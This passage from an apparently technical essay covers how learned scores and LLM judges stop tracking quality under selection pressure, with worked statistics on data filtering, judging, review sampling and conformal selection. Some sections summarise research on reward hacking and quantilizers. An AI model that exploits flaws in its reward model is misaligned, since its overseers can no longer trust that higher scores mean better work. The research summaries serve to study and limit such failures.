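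The researchers reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61 by telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30. Replacing the small models with coin flips would have reduced it from 82 to 41, so the second result is less impressive than it looks. Coin flips would also make the screener worse at recognising good applicants.

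### When adaptation improves the document

People often argue that a clearer paper is a better paper, so authors who revise for a score may also be helping their readers. The evidence partly supports this. For *LLM-REVal*, annotators checked whether AI-guided revisions of 22 papers had dealt with the original criticisms. They set aside 56 that rewriting could not address, such as requests for further comparisons, and found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the other 174. *APRES* (2026) likewise reports that its automatic revision system is better at fixing flaws in presentation than flaws in the science. The system cannot rerun experiments, so it cannot change how well a paper's method works.

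Adaptation is good when the fastest way to raise a score is to improve the document. In the earlier example, suppose each unit of a feature adds *w* points and takes *c* hours. Authors choose the feature with the highest *w*/*c*, so documents improve if that feature also raises quality and authors have time to add enough of it to pass. Boxes worth one point had a ratio of 1, against 0.5 for worked examples. Cutting their value to 0.4 points lowered their ratio to 0.4, so authors would choose worked examples instead.

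Raising the threshold does not change these ratios. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where people can improve or manipulate their features. The cost and effectiveness of the two options determine the general pattern of behaviour, while the threshold only changes who chooses which. If improvement costs too much, everyone who responds manipulates. This is a problem for AI peer review, where a rewrite costs cents and a new experiment can take weeks.

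Checking the substance of papers makes surface changes less worthwhile. In a model from You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, reviewers verify a share *q* of papers and judge the rest by appearances. An author puts a share *e* of their effort into substance and the rest into appearances, choosing *e* to maximise

f(*e*) + (1 − *q*) × γ × (1 − *e*),

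where f(*e*) is the reward for substance and γ is how well effort on appearances pays when nobody checks. If f(*e*) = 2*e* − *e*² and γ = 2.5, authors put half their effort into substance when reviewers verify 60% of papers, and none when they verify 20%. Cheaper writing tools raise γ, so reviewers would have to verify more papers to keep authors working on substance.

The scores might give little warning of this collapse. You and colleagues show that the correlation between score and merit is 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*), where *r* is the variance of the errors in judging by appearances divided by the variance of merit. If *r* is 1 and reviewers verify only 20% of papers (*q* = 0.2), the correlation is still 0.78. The formula takes the spread of merit as given, so it can't show whether the papers as a whole are getting worse.

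## How to tell that a score has stopped tracking quality

Developers usually check a learned score by measuring its correlation with trusted labels on a sample of documents. That correlation is calculated over the whole pool, but a strict filter keeps only the top-ranked documents. In the earlier example, the text-extraction fault made the top 1,000 pages no better than average but lowered the correlation across the pool only from 0.60 to 0.57, a drop few people would notice.

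A more useful check is to label random pages from several narrow score bands near the top. A band whose pages are worse than those in the band below is a warning sign. With 100 labels per band and the spread of quality in that example, a developer would usually detect a drop of 0.3 standard deviations but not one of 0.1.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Best-of-*n* selection has a similar problem, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the dataset's reference scores was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

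Landesberg measured how much the judge's choices helped with

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Recovery was 21%. The judge picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation was higher because some prompts are easier than others for every model. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge that gives low scores to all four answers to a hard prompt raises the overall correlation, but those scores don't help to choose between the answers. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. If four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score,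 the system picks one at random and gets 0.74 on average.

Easy cases make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at comparing good answers. A test sample full of spam and broken menus would inflate a web classifier's results in the same way. Rescaling the scores can also mislead. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by an average of about 23% but barely changed recovery, because it left the ranking of the answers almost unchanged.

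Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than scoring them separately. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included an obviously bad answer. The benefit is less certain with four answers, where comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge instead of four. Comparing only some of the pairs gave 51% recovery, but pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that counted the cost of each call. Pairwise judging is impractical for a web filter because a million pages form about 500 billion pairs.

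Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, with a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and 69% recovery. For all five judges tested, the overall correlation was still higher than the correlation within prompts.

### Grading with the metric that made the selection

A developer who cannot afford human labels may grade the selected documents with an automatic metric. If the same metric also selected the documents, its scores will overstate their quality. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference and studies it in machine translation, where developers use learned metrics both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished system.

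They started with 10 million example translations and made four selections of 80,000, one at random and the others by top score on each of three learned metrics. They then trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on each selection. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. BLEU, in the last column, is an older measure that counts words and phrases shared with a human translation.

| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
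|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

All three filters beat random selection on all four measures, so filtering probably helped. But each of the three learned metrics gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so together they did not identify a single best filter. The experiment had no human ratings to resolve the disagreement.

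Interference was stronger when a metric chose the final translation. Using a related metric, COMET, to pick from 20 candidates raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. In a 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET this way came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

Developers often grade with a different learned metric, but this only partly avoids the problem, because many of these metrics have similar designs and training data and so share the same biases. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, another learned metric, the COMET scores were also distorted, though less severely.

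Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, is trained on translations from systems that did not use COMET. It learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics, then replaces the suspect COMET scores with these predictions. It needs no human ratings, but it barely improved agreement with human rankings. MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and plain COMET 0.8277, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among the strongest systems, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 that the researchers tried on the same test data.

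Comparing very different kinds of metric can reveal a problem, but it can't show which metric is right. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used one learned metric to choose among up to 1,024 translations, then scored the chosen translations with other metrics. Averaged over six widely used language pairs, the learned metrics kept rising as candidates were added, while BLEU slipped after 16 to 32 candidates. Human raters agreed with the learned metrics. For English to Japanese, choosing from 1,024 candidates raised the smallest model's human rating from 46 to 62 out of 100, although the raters saw only 50 passages per model. For English to Icelandic, the learned metrics also rose and BLEU fell for most models, but here the fall in BLEU reflected a real problem, because many of the chosen translations contained text from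 unrelated languages such as Chinese. A developer who sees such a disagreement should ask people to read some of the output.

### Sampling the documents a filter discarded

Reading only the selected documents cannot show how many good ones the filter missed. Lawyers and medical researchers routinely have to estimate this number. In a large lawsuit, a company may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents, and people read from the top until they stop and discard the rest unread. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines *elusion* as the share of the unread documents that are relevant.

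Suppose a review finds 900 relevant documents and discards 90,000. The lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discards and find 3 relevant ones, so elusion is about 0.2%. That sounds negligible, but 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 documents, which gives an estimated recall of

900 / (900 + 180) = 83%.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on only three relevant documents found among the discards. A 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.04% to 0.58%, or 37 to 526 missed documents, so recall could be from 63% to 96%. Reading four times as many discards and finding 12 relevant ones would narrow the range to about 74% to 91%.

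A review can miss relevant documents even when a sample of its discards contains none. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. If the 1,500 sampled discards had contained no relevant documents, the 95% upper limit would still have been about 180 missed documents.

A standard sample size doesn't solve this problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 90,000 discarded documents, 2 percentage points is 1,800 documents, twice as many as the review found. The margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but lawyers should still set the sample size by the precision they need for recall. The size required also depends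 on how many relevant documents the review has already found. In an example from *There is no one size fits all sample size*, by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, finding 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discards gives an estimated recall of 83% to 99%, because the review had already found 4,000.

Elusion sampling also assumes that people judged every document correctly when they read it. Suppose the reviewers in the first example had read and rejected another 9,100 documents, and 2% of those were relevant. Those 182 missed documents would lower recall from 83% to 71%, but elusion sampling would not find them because it only samples unread documents.

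This error can be large. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A team of 24 people read documents in the order that ranking software suggested. A sample of the unread documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, put recall at 64%. The reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

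The remedy is to sample the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected as well as those they never read. Courts in two American lawsuits, one involving Uber and the other insulin prices, ordered this after the defendants proposed sampling only the unread documents. Douglas Forrest, who reports these orders for ACEDS, has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter checks. But his argument doesn't depend on his role in the cases, and *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) also finds that recall estimates are valid only if they use independent judgements of relevance, which lawyers seldom obtain. Checkers who know that a document was rejected may be inclined to reject it again.

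A developer can check a web filter in the same way by mixing kept and discarded pages and asking people to rate them without seeing the scores. Good pages are usually much more common in a web crawl than relevant documents are in a lawsuit, so 400 labels from each group would be enough to estimate its share of good pages to within about 5 percentage points. Rating pages one at a time can't reveal a loss of variety, which is why Gao tracked the share of book-like text. It also doesn't explain why the filter makes mistakes, although rewriting pages in a new style can show whether style is one reason.

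### Deciding when to stop

Deciding how far down a ranking to read is the same choice as setting a cutoff. A common rule is to estimate recall repeatedly during the review and stop as soon as the estimate passes the target. Because estimates fluctuate, the first one to pass is often too high. A developer who tries many cutoffs and accepts the first that passes a quality check runs the same risk.

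*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping rules on 81 collections of research abstracts that people had already screened in full, so the correct stopping point was known. One rule estimated the number of relevant abstracts from an initial random sample and stopped when the review had found 95% of that number. It stopped too early in 51% of the simulations, as we would expect from an estimate that is about as likely to be too low as too high.

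Another popular rule, stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant abstracts, did far worse, finding only 34% of the relevant ones on average. Relevant abstracts often come in clusters, so a long run of irrelevant ones may just mean that the software hasn't found the next cluster yet. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test in which stopping after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row gave a recall of 53% or less in the worst 5% of runs. The most common amount of work saved in that test was zero.

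Only one rule, CMH, never stopped before reaching its target. It tests the hypothesis that the review has missed the target and stops when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. But after reaching a target of 95%, reviewers still had to read an average of 34% of the abstracts that remained at that point. One of the rule's two inventors is an author of the study, but the simulations and code are public.

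Many researchers don't report how they decided when to stop reading. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 research reviews in which software had excluded studies that no one had read, and 57 of them gave no stopping rule.

### Correcting an average with a few labels

Sometimes a developer only needs to know the average quality of a collection. A model can score every document cheaply, but its scores may be too high. People can label a random sample, which shows how large the error is. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

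corrected average = average score of all *N* documents + average of (label − score) over the *n* labelled documents.

Suppose a filter keeps 100,000 pages with an average score of 3.4. People rate a random 400 of them, and their ratings average 0.8 points below the filter's scores for those pages, so the corrected average is 2.6. If the differences between ratings and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval is about 2.5 to 2.7. This interval is valid even if the filter's scores are badly biased, as long as the sample is random and the human ratings are sound.

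The scores reduce the number of labels needed only if they help predict the ratings, and they do this less well after strict selection. For the whole pool in the earlier example, where quality and scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the method needs 20% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings. For the top 10% of pages, where the correlation is only 0.29, it needs about 5% fewer. The method also corrects only the average, so it does not show which pages have the wrong scores.

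### Where to spend the labels

Labels are more informative where the model makes larger errors, so it can make sense to check some documents more often than others. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* for companies choosing the best of several customer-service systems. They prove that if the model's bias differs between systems, scores alone can't guarantee the right choice, however many a company collects. Their algorithm therefore scores every case with a model and, after each score, sets the probability that a person will audit the case.

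A plain average of the audited cases would give the wrong answer. Suppose a model overrates 100 doubtful documents by 0.5 points each and scores another 900 correctly, so its average error is 0.05. If people audit all the doubtful documents and a random 90 of the others, the average error among the audited ones is 0.26. Ao and colleagues correct for this by dividing each audited difference by its chance of selection:

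corrected average = average score + (1/*N*) × sum over audited documents of (label − score) / π,

where π is the document's chance of an audit. The 90 ordinary documents each had a 10% chance, so each counts ten times, and the estimated error returns to 0.05. If every document has the same chance, this is essentially the previous formula.

For a fixed number of audits, the estimate is most precise when each document's audit probability, π, is proportional to the square root of the model's average squared error on documents of that kind. If the average squared error is 0.25 for half the documents and 0.05 for the rest, the first half should get about 2.2 times as many audits, which saves about 13% over uniform auditing. Ao and colleagues report larger savings in simulations, where their method cut the total cost of scores and audits by 48% to 50%. In a test on customer-support tickets, it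 chose the best system in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by about 90%. The saving therefore depends heavily on how uneven the errors are and how hard the systems are to tell apart.

To learn where the errors are, the method must keep auditing every kind of document at some minimum rate. It can't detect errors in a group it never audits, and if it audits a group very rarely, a single surprising label gets a huge weight. This matters for a quality filter because the top-scoring pages, where the filter looks confident, may contain the worst errors. Ao and colleagues assume that one audit costs 20 times as much as one model score, for example $0.20 and $0.01. Expert ratings of long documents would cost far more.

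### Has the scorer changed, or the documents?

When a company uses another model to score its chatbot, the average score may fall because the chatbot has become worse or because the judging model's supplier has updated that model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of documents that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Since the anchors and their labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between score and label must come from the judge.

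Frequent checks create many chances for a false alarm. A common method repeats a statistical test after every new score, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. In Li's experiment, this method raised an alarm in 75% of the score streams where nothing had changed.

In Li's alternative, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the judge has changed, using only earlier results to size each bet. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever grows 100-fold and triggers a false alarm is at most 1%. Li ran ten such series of bets, one for harsher and one for more lenient scoring on each of five criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasted.

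A second set of bets looks for falling scores among new documents. If the alarm from the anchors comes first, or soon after the alarm from the new documents, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. Li tested the rule on 60 simulated streams of chatbot answers, with 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new answers. The rule detected a real change of model version, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all 60 streams, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

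A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowers the scores of new documents, which can make the product look worse. When the rule allowed the anchors an extra 300 documents to trigger an alarm, it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries.

This version of the system cost about 64% as much as running the expensive judge on every document, not counting the human labels. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most real declines in the product. Even the more expensive version missed about a third of the declines in the chatbot streams. If the judge and the product change together, the rule attributes the change only to the judge, so the company has to check the product again after fixing the judge. The anchors can also go out of date if people's standards change, and an anchor set that mixes many topics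 may not reveal a change that affects only one.

Anchors also cannot detect Goodhart's law when it arises from changes in the documents. Suppose writers learn that summary boxes raise their scores and add them to every page. The old anchors contain none of these boxes, so the judge scores them as before, while the average score of new pages rises. Neither alarm would sound, because the judge has not changed and the second set of bets tests only for falling scores. The developer would need fresh human labels on the new pages, especially the highest-scoring ones, to notice the problem.

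## How to correct the score or select more cautiously

A developer who finds that the highest-scoring pages are worse than the ones just below them can select less aggressively or try to repair the score. Selecting less aggressively limits the harm from undiscovered flaws, but it gives up some of the benefit where the score is right. Repairs avoid that loss, but most of them fix only known flaws.

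### Sampling by score

A hard cutoff leaves nothing to chance. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tested a softer rule. They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria, such as which text had more educational value, and trained a small model to give each text a rating *s* that predicted these choices. They then rated 260 billion tokens of text and drew 30 billion at random, giving each document a chance of selection proportional to

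e^(*s*/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the ratings affect selection. Near 0, the rule selects only the top-rated documents, and at very high values the ratings have almost no effect. The researchers scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1, so at τ = 2 a document two standard deviations above average is about 7.4 times as likely to be selected as a document two standard deviations below.

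The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks and perplexity for 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different selection. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. A model trained on randomly selected text had an average accuracy of 44.9 and a perplexity of 8.96.

| Criterion | Accuracy, top documents | Accuracy, sampled at τ = 2 | Perplexity, top documents | Perplexity, sampled at τ = 2 |
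|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |

Sampling documents instead of taking the top-scoring ones made no difference to average accuracy for educational value, the best criterion. It helped most with required expertise and writing style, whose top documents made worse training data than random text. Sampling therefore protects against a poor score. It also spread the gains more evenly across tasks. Sampling by educational value improved performance on all ten, while taking the top documents worsened performance on at least one under every criterion.

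The experiment doesn't show that randomness itself helped, because sampling at τ = 2 also selects much less strongly for high ratings. If the ratings are roughly normal, taking the top 30 billion tokens raises the average rating by about 1.7 standard deviations, while sampling raises it by about 0.5. Discarding the bottom 30% of documents and choosing at random from the rest would also raise it by about 0.5, but Wettig and colleagues did not try that.

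Sampling also reduces the effect of the score's mistakes without eliminating it. Some documents that taught nothing got high ratings for educational value because they were about schools or universities. When the researchers sampled 10% of a collection of "about me" web pages by educational value, they kept 16% of the pages about research and universities and 6% of those about women's fashion. Taking the top 10% instead made such imbalances much larger.

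Marin's more recent scheme, which sets a separate sampling rate for each group of text, is a more flexible version of the single temperature.

### Quotas by topic

A quota protects variety directly by ranking pages within each topic and keeping the same share of each. In the earlier pool of 60% news, 39% guides and 1% worked solutions, the top 1% overall was all solutions. Keeping the top 1% of each kind would leave the proportions unchanged. *Organize the Web* found that this sort of selection works better than choosing at random from the same mixture of categories.

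Quotas fail when the categories are too broad. In *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues fixed the shares of Wikipedia, books, GitHub and the other sources, yet selecting the top-scoring documents still raised perplexity from 8.96 to more than 10.5. Most of the text came from two web crawls, and no quota protected the variety within them.

Quotas for narrow categories force weak material in. If nearly every page on a topic is an advertisement, a quota keeps the best advertisements. Quotas also don't filter out imitations that outscore good pages on the same topic.

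### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a cautious alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks the options by score, and picks one at random from the top share *q* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

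When sampling from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base distribution's when sampling from the top 10%, and 100 times when sampling from the top 1%. This limit holds however wrong the score is, as long as harm can't be negative.

A hard filter is already a quantilizer if the developer trains on everything it keeps. The idea matters more for best-of-*n*, which picks the single highest-scoring answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two ordinary answers each have a probability of 49%, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. A rare answer has a probability of 2%, a quality of only 0.4, and the highest proxy score, 0.64. Applying the quantilizer to these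 numbers gives the following results:

| Rule | Chance of the rare answer | Mean proxy score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| Random from the top 50% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Random from the top 10% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Random from the top 5% | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| Always the top answer | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The quantilizer beats always taking the top answer in every row, but at 5% it does worse than no selection. *Embedded Agency* describes *q* as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until a failure that may be sudden. Someone who saw only the proxy scores in the table would keep adjusting *q* in the same direction.

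*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8, but ten of them have a corrupt signal and a true reward of 0. An agent that picks among the 100 at random gets an average true reward of at least 0.72, while an agent that picks the highest observed reward may end up in a corrupt state and get 0.

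Both results depend on bad options being rare in the base distribution. The essay *when to use quantilization* defends this assumption for a human teacher, because people may forget to include some failures in a reward function but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That argument doesn't carry over to a web crawl, because strangers wrote its pages for their own reasons. If 1% of the pool consists of imitations, they could make up one-tenth of the top 10% and all of the top 1%.

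MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit weakens in a retraining loop because the factor of 1/*q* compounds with each round.

### Stopping before quality falls

A developer can also tighten a filter, or train against a score, until a gold measure of quality stops improving. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats true reward as a function of optimisation pressure. The best stopping point is the function's peak, and the size of the drop after the peak measures how severe the Goodhart effect is.

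The benefit of stopping early depends on how much true reward rises before it starts to fall. In a numerical example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, optimising one flawed proxy raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40, so stopping at the peak would have more than doubled the initial reward. With a second proxy, true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimise at all.

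In a more realistic case, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counselling against a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. They tracked its progress with MindEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall, but the same kind of training reached 3.92 when the researchers added penalties for specific bad habits.

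The other difficulty is that quality may decline without warning. In the example of the text-extraction fault, mean quality rose with each stricter cutoff until it suddenly dropped to the pool average. A developer could discover that limit only by going past it. With a filter, this does little harm because the developer can return to the looser cutoff, provided that they label some of the documents selected by the stricter one before training a large model on them.

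### Choosing a cutoff with an error guarantee

Conformal selection uses a labelled sample to find a cutoff that keeps the share of bad documents below a target. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for tasks such as shortlisting job applicants and candidate drugs. For a document filter, it works like this:

1. Decide what counts as a good document and what share of bad ones, *q*, is acceptable.
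2. Label a calibration set of *n* random documents from the same source as the candidates. None of them may have helped to train the score.
3. Count the bad calibration documents that score at least as high as a given candidate. The candidate's *p*-value is 1 plus that number, divided by *n* + 1.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With *m* candidates, find the largest *k* for which at least *k* candidates have *p*-values of *q* × *k*/*m* or less, and select every candidate at or below that limit.

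Suppose 3 of 999 calibration documents are bad and score at least as high as a candidate. The candidate's *p*-value is (1 + 3)/1,000, or 0.004. With 10,000 candidates and a target of 10%, the limit for *k* = 400 is 0.1 × 400/10,000, which is also 0.004. The candidate therefore passes if at least 400 candidates have *p*-values of 0.004 or less. It can also pass as part of a longer shortlist, for example if at least 1,000 candidates have *p*-values of 0.01 or less.

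From the *p*-value of 0.004, we estimate that about 0.4% of the pool, or 40 of 10,000 documents, are bad documents that score this high. If 400 candidates score this high, the 40 bad ones are 10% of them, which is just acceptable. If only 200 do, the bad ones are 20%, and the rule requires another cutoff.

Jin and Candès tested the method on molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. With a target error rate of 10%, the method shortlisted an average of 26.5 molecules from a pool of about 8,000. The actual error rate was 9.6%, but the shortlist contained only 8% of the active molecules. With a 50% target, the shortlist grew to 240 molecules and contained 41% of the active ones. A strict target can therefore discard most of what the developer wants if the score is weak.

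A more obvious approach, picking every molecule that a standard conformal method classed as active with 90% confidence, did much worse, and about 80% of the picks were wrong. The 90% applied to all molecules on average, not to the ones picked.

Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains, so a single shortlist can be worse than the target. The guarantee also depends on the labels. In their hiring test, Jin and Candès counted applicants as qualified if they had received a job offer. A guarantee based on such labels limits disagreement with past recruiters, who may have been wrong.

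Conformal selection also can't improve a bad ranking. In the extraction example, faulty pages fill the top 1,000 places but make up 10% of the top 10,000. About half of the faulty pages are below average, so a developer who counts below-average pages as bad would find that fewer than 10% of the top 10,000 are bad. The rule would accept that selection, including the faulty pages.

### When new documents differ from the calibration set

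The estimate of 40 bad documents assumes that candidates resemble the calibration set. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculates what happens when bad documents are more common among the candidates but score no higher than before. If 20% of the calibration documents are bad and 80% of the candidates are, a 10% target can allow an error rate of almost 40%, because bad documents are four times as common as in the calibration set.

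A new kind of bad document can do more damage. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 candidates are imitations that outscore every bad document in the calibration set. Each has a *p*-value of 0.001, and the limit for *k* = 100 is also 0.001, so all 100 pass even if no other candidate does. Choi constructs cases like this in which a little contamination raises the error rate to nearly 100%.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, show the problem in real data. They used conformal selection to find molecules with high lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fats, among candidates whose chemical structures were absent from the training data. The target error rate was 20%. The actual rate was about 30% when the calibration set contained familiar structures, but was consistent with the target when it contained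 new ones.

Employers and universities have a similar problem because they know only how the people they accepted turned out. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) corrects for this by giving each calibration case a weight equal to the frequency of its features among the candidates divided by their frequency in the calibration set.

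For example, suppose 99 of the 999 calibration documents are forum posts, but forum posts make up half of the candidates. Each calibration forum post then gets a weight of about 5, and every other calibration document gets about 0.56. If the candidate and the three bad documents that outscore it are all forum posts, the candidate's *p*-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.02. Weighting also makes the *p*-values depend on one another in a way that can invalidate the proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, so Jin and Candès replace it with a more complicated procedure.

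Weights work only if documents with the same features are equally likely to be good in the calibration set and among the new documents. That assumption fails when authors adapt. Once everyone adds summary boxes, pages with a box are less likely to be good than before, and weighting the old pages can't reveal that change. Weights also can't help with kinds of documents that are missing from the calibration set.

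The safest remedy is to label a random sample of the new pool, but a small sample makes short selections impossible. With *n* labelled documents, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so any selection from *m* candidates at target *q* must contain at least *m*/(*q* × (*n* + 1)) documents. For 10,000 candidates and a 10% target, the minimum is 100 documents with a sample of 999, but 991 with a sample of 100. Choi shows that adding bad documents from an old sample can lower this minimum, but only if old and new bad documents have similar scores. Without that assumption, a correction restores the guarantee but never selects a document that would have been rejected using the new sample alone.

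### Combining several scorers

Averaging the scores of several models (an ensemble) reduces errors that the models make independently. In the normal example, one score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and the top 10% of pages by that score have a mean quality of 1.05. Averaging five equally good scorers with independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.86 and the mean quality to 1.51.

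Shared errors limit this benefit. If the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging five gives a correlation of only 0.70, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.73. Scorers often share a lot of their errors. For example, averaging FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the two from Nvidia would not remove their shared preference for Wikipedia's style.

Pessimistic scoring goes further by marking a document down when the scorers disagree, or by taking the lowest score. This works well when only one scorer overrates a document, but it can favour documents that all the scorers overrate. Suppose three scorers rate one page 4, 4 and 4 and another 5, 4 and 3. Both pages average 4, but subtracting the standard deviation leaves the first at 4 and lowers the second to 3. If all three scorers overrate the first page for its encyclopedic style, it still gets no penalty, because their scores agree.

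Ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. Baldo and colleagues, who cite this paper and work by Coste and colleagues, add that a model trained against reward models, even a combination of them, will probably still find something to exploit.

Pessimism can also do harm when there is nothing to exploit. Srivastava and Kassetty used several methods to choose the most promising 15% of their molecules and counted the hits, meaning molecules that reached a high lipophilicity threshold.

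| Method | Share that were hits |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted value | 61.5% |
| Same, after dropping the 20% least like the training data | 60.7% |
| Same, after dropping the 20% with the widest prediction intervals | 59.1% |
| Same, after dropping the 20% on which an ensemble disagreed most | 59.0% |
| Highest lower bound of the prediction interval | 44.4% |

Dropping molecules with wide intervals or high ensemble disagreement never helped significantly in 20 combinations of settings and did significant harm in 16. The interval widths mainly reflected how much the measured values of similar molecules varied, and to a lesser extent how unfamiliar a molecule was, even though unfamiliarity predicted the errors better. The test covered only one property and used an ensemble of only three members, but it shows that a scorer's uncertainty may not identify the candidates whose scores are least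 reliable.

### Relabelling the top and retraining

A more direct fix is to label some high-scoring documents and retrain the scorer on them. The top of the ranking is the best place to look for flaws that raise the score. In the earlier example, 300 random pages from the strict selection would include about 200 imitations, compared with about 11 in 300 random pages from the loose selection. A classifier would therefore learn far more about imitations from the strict sample.

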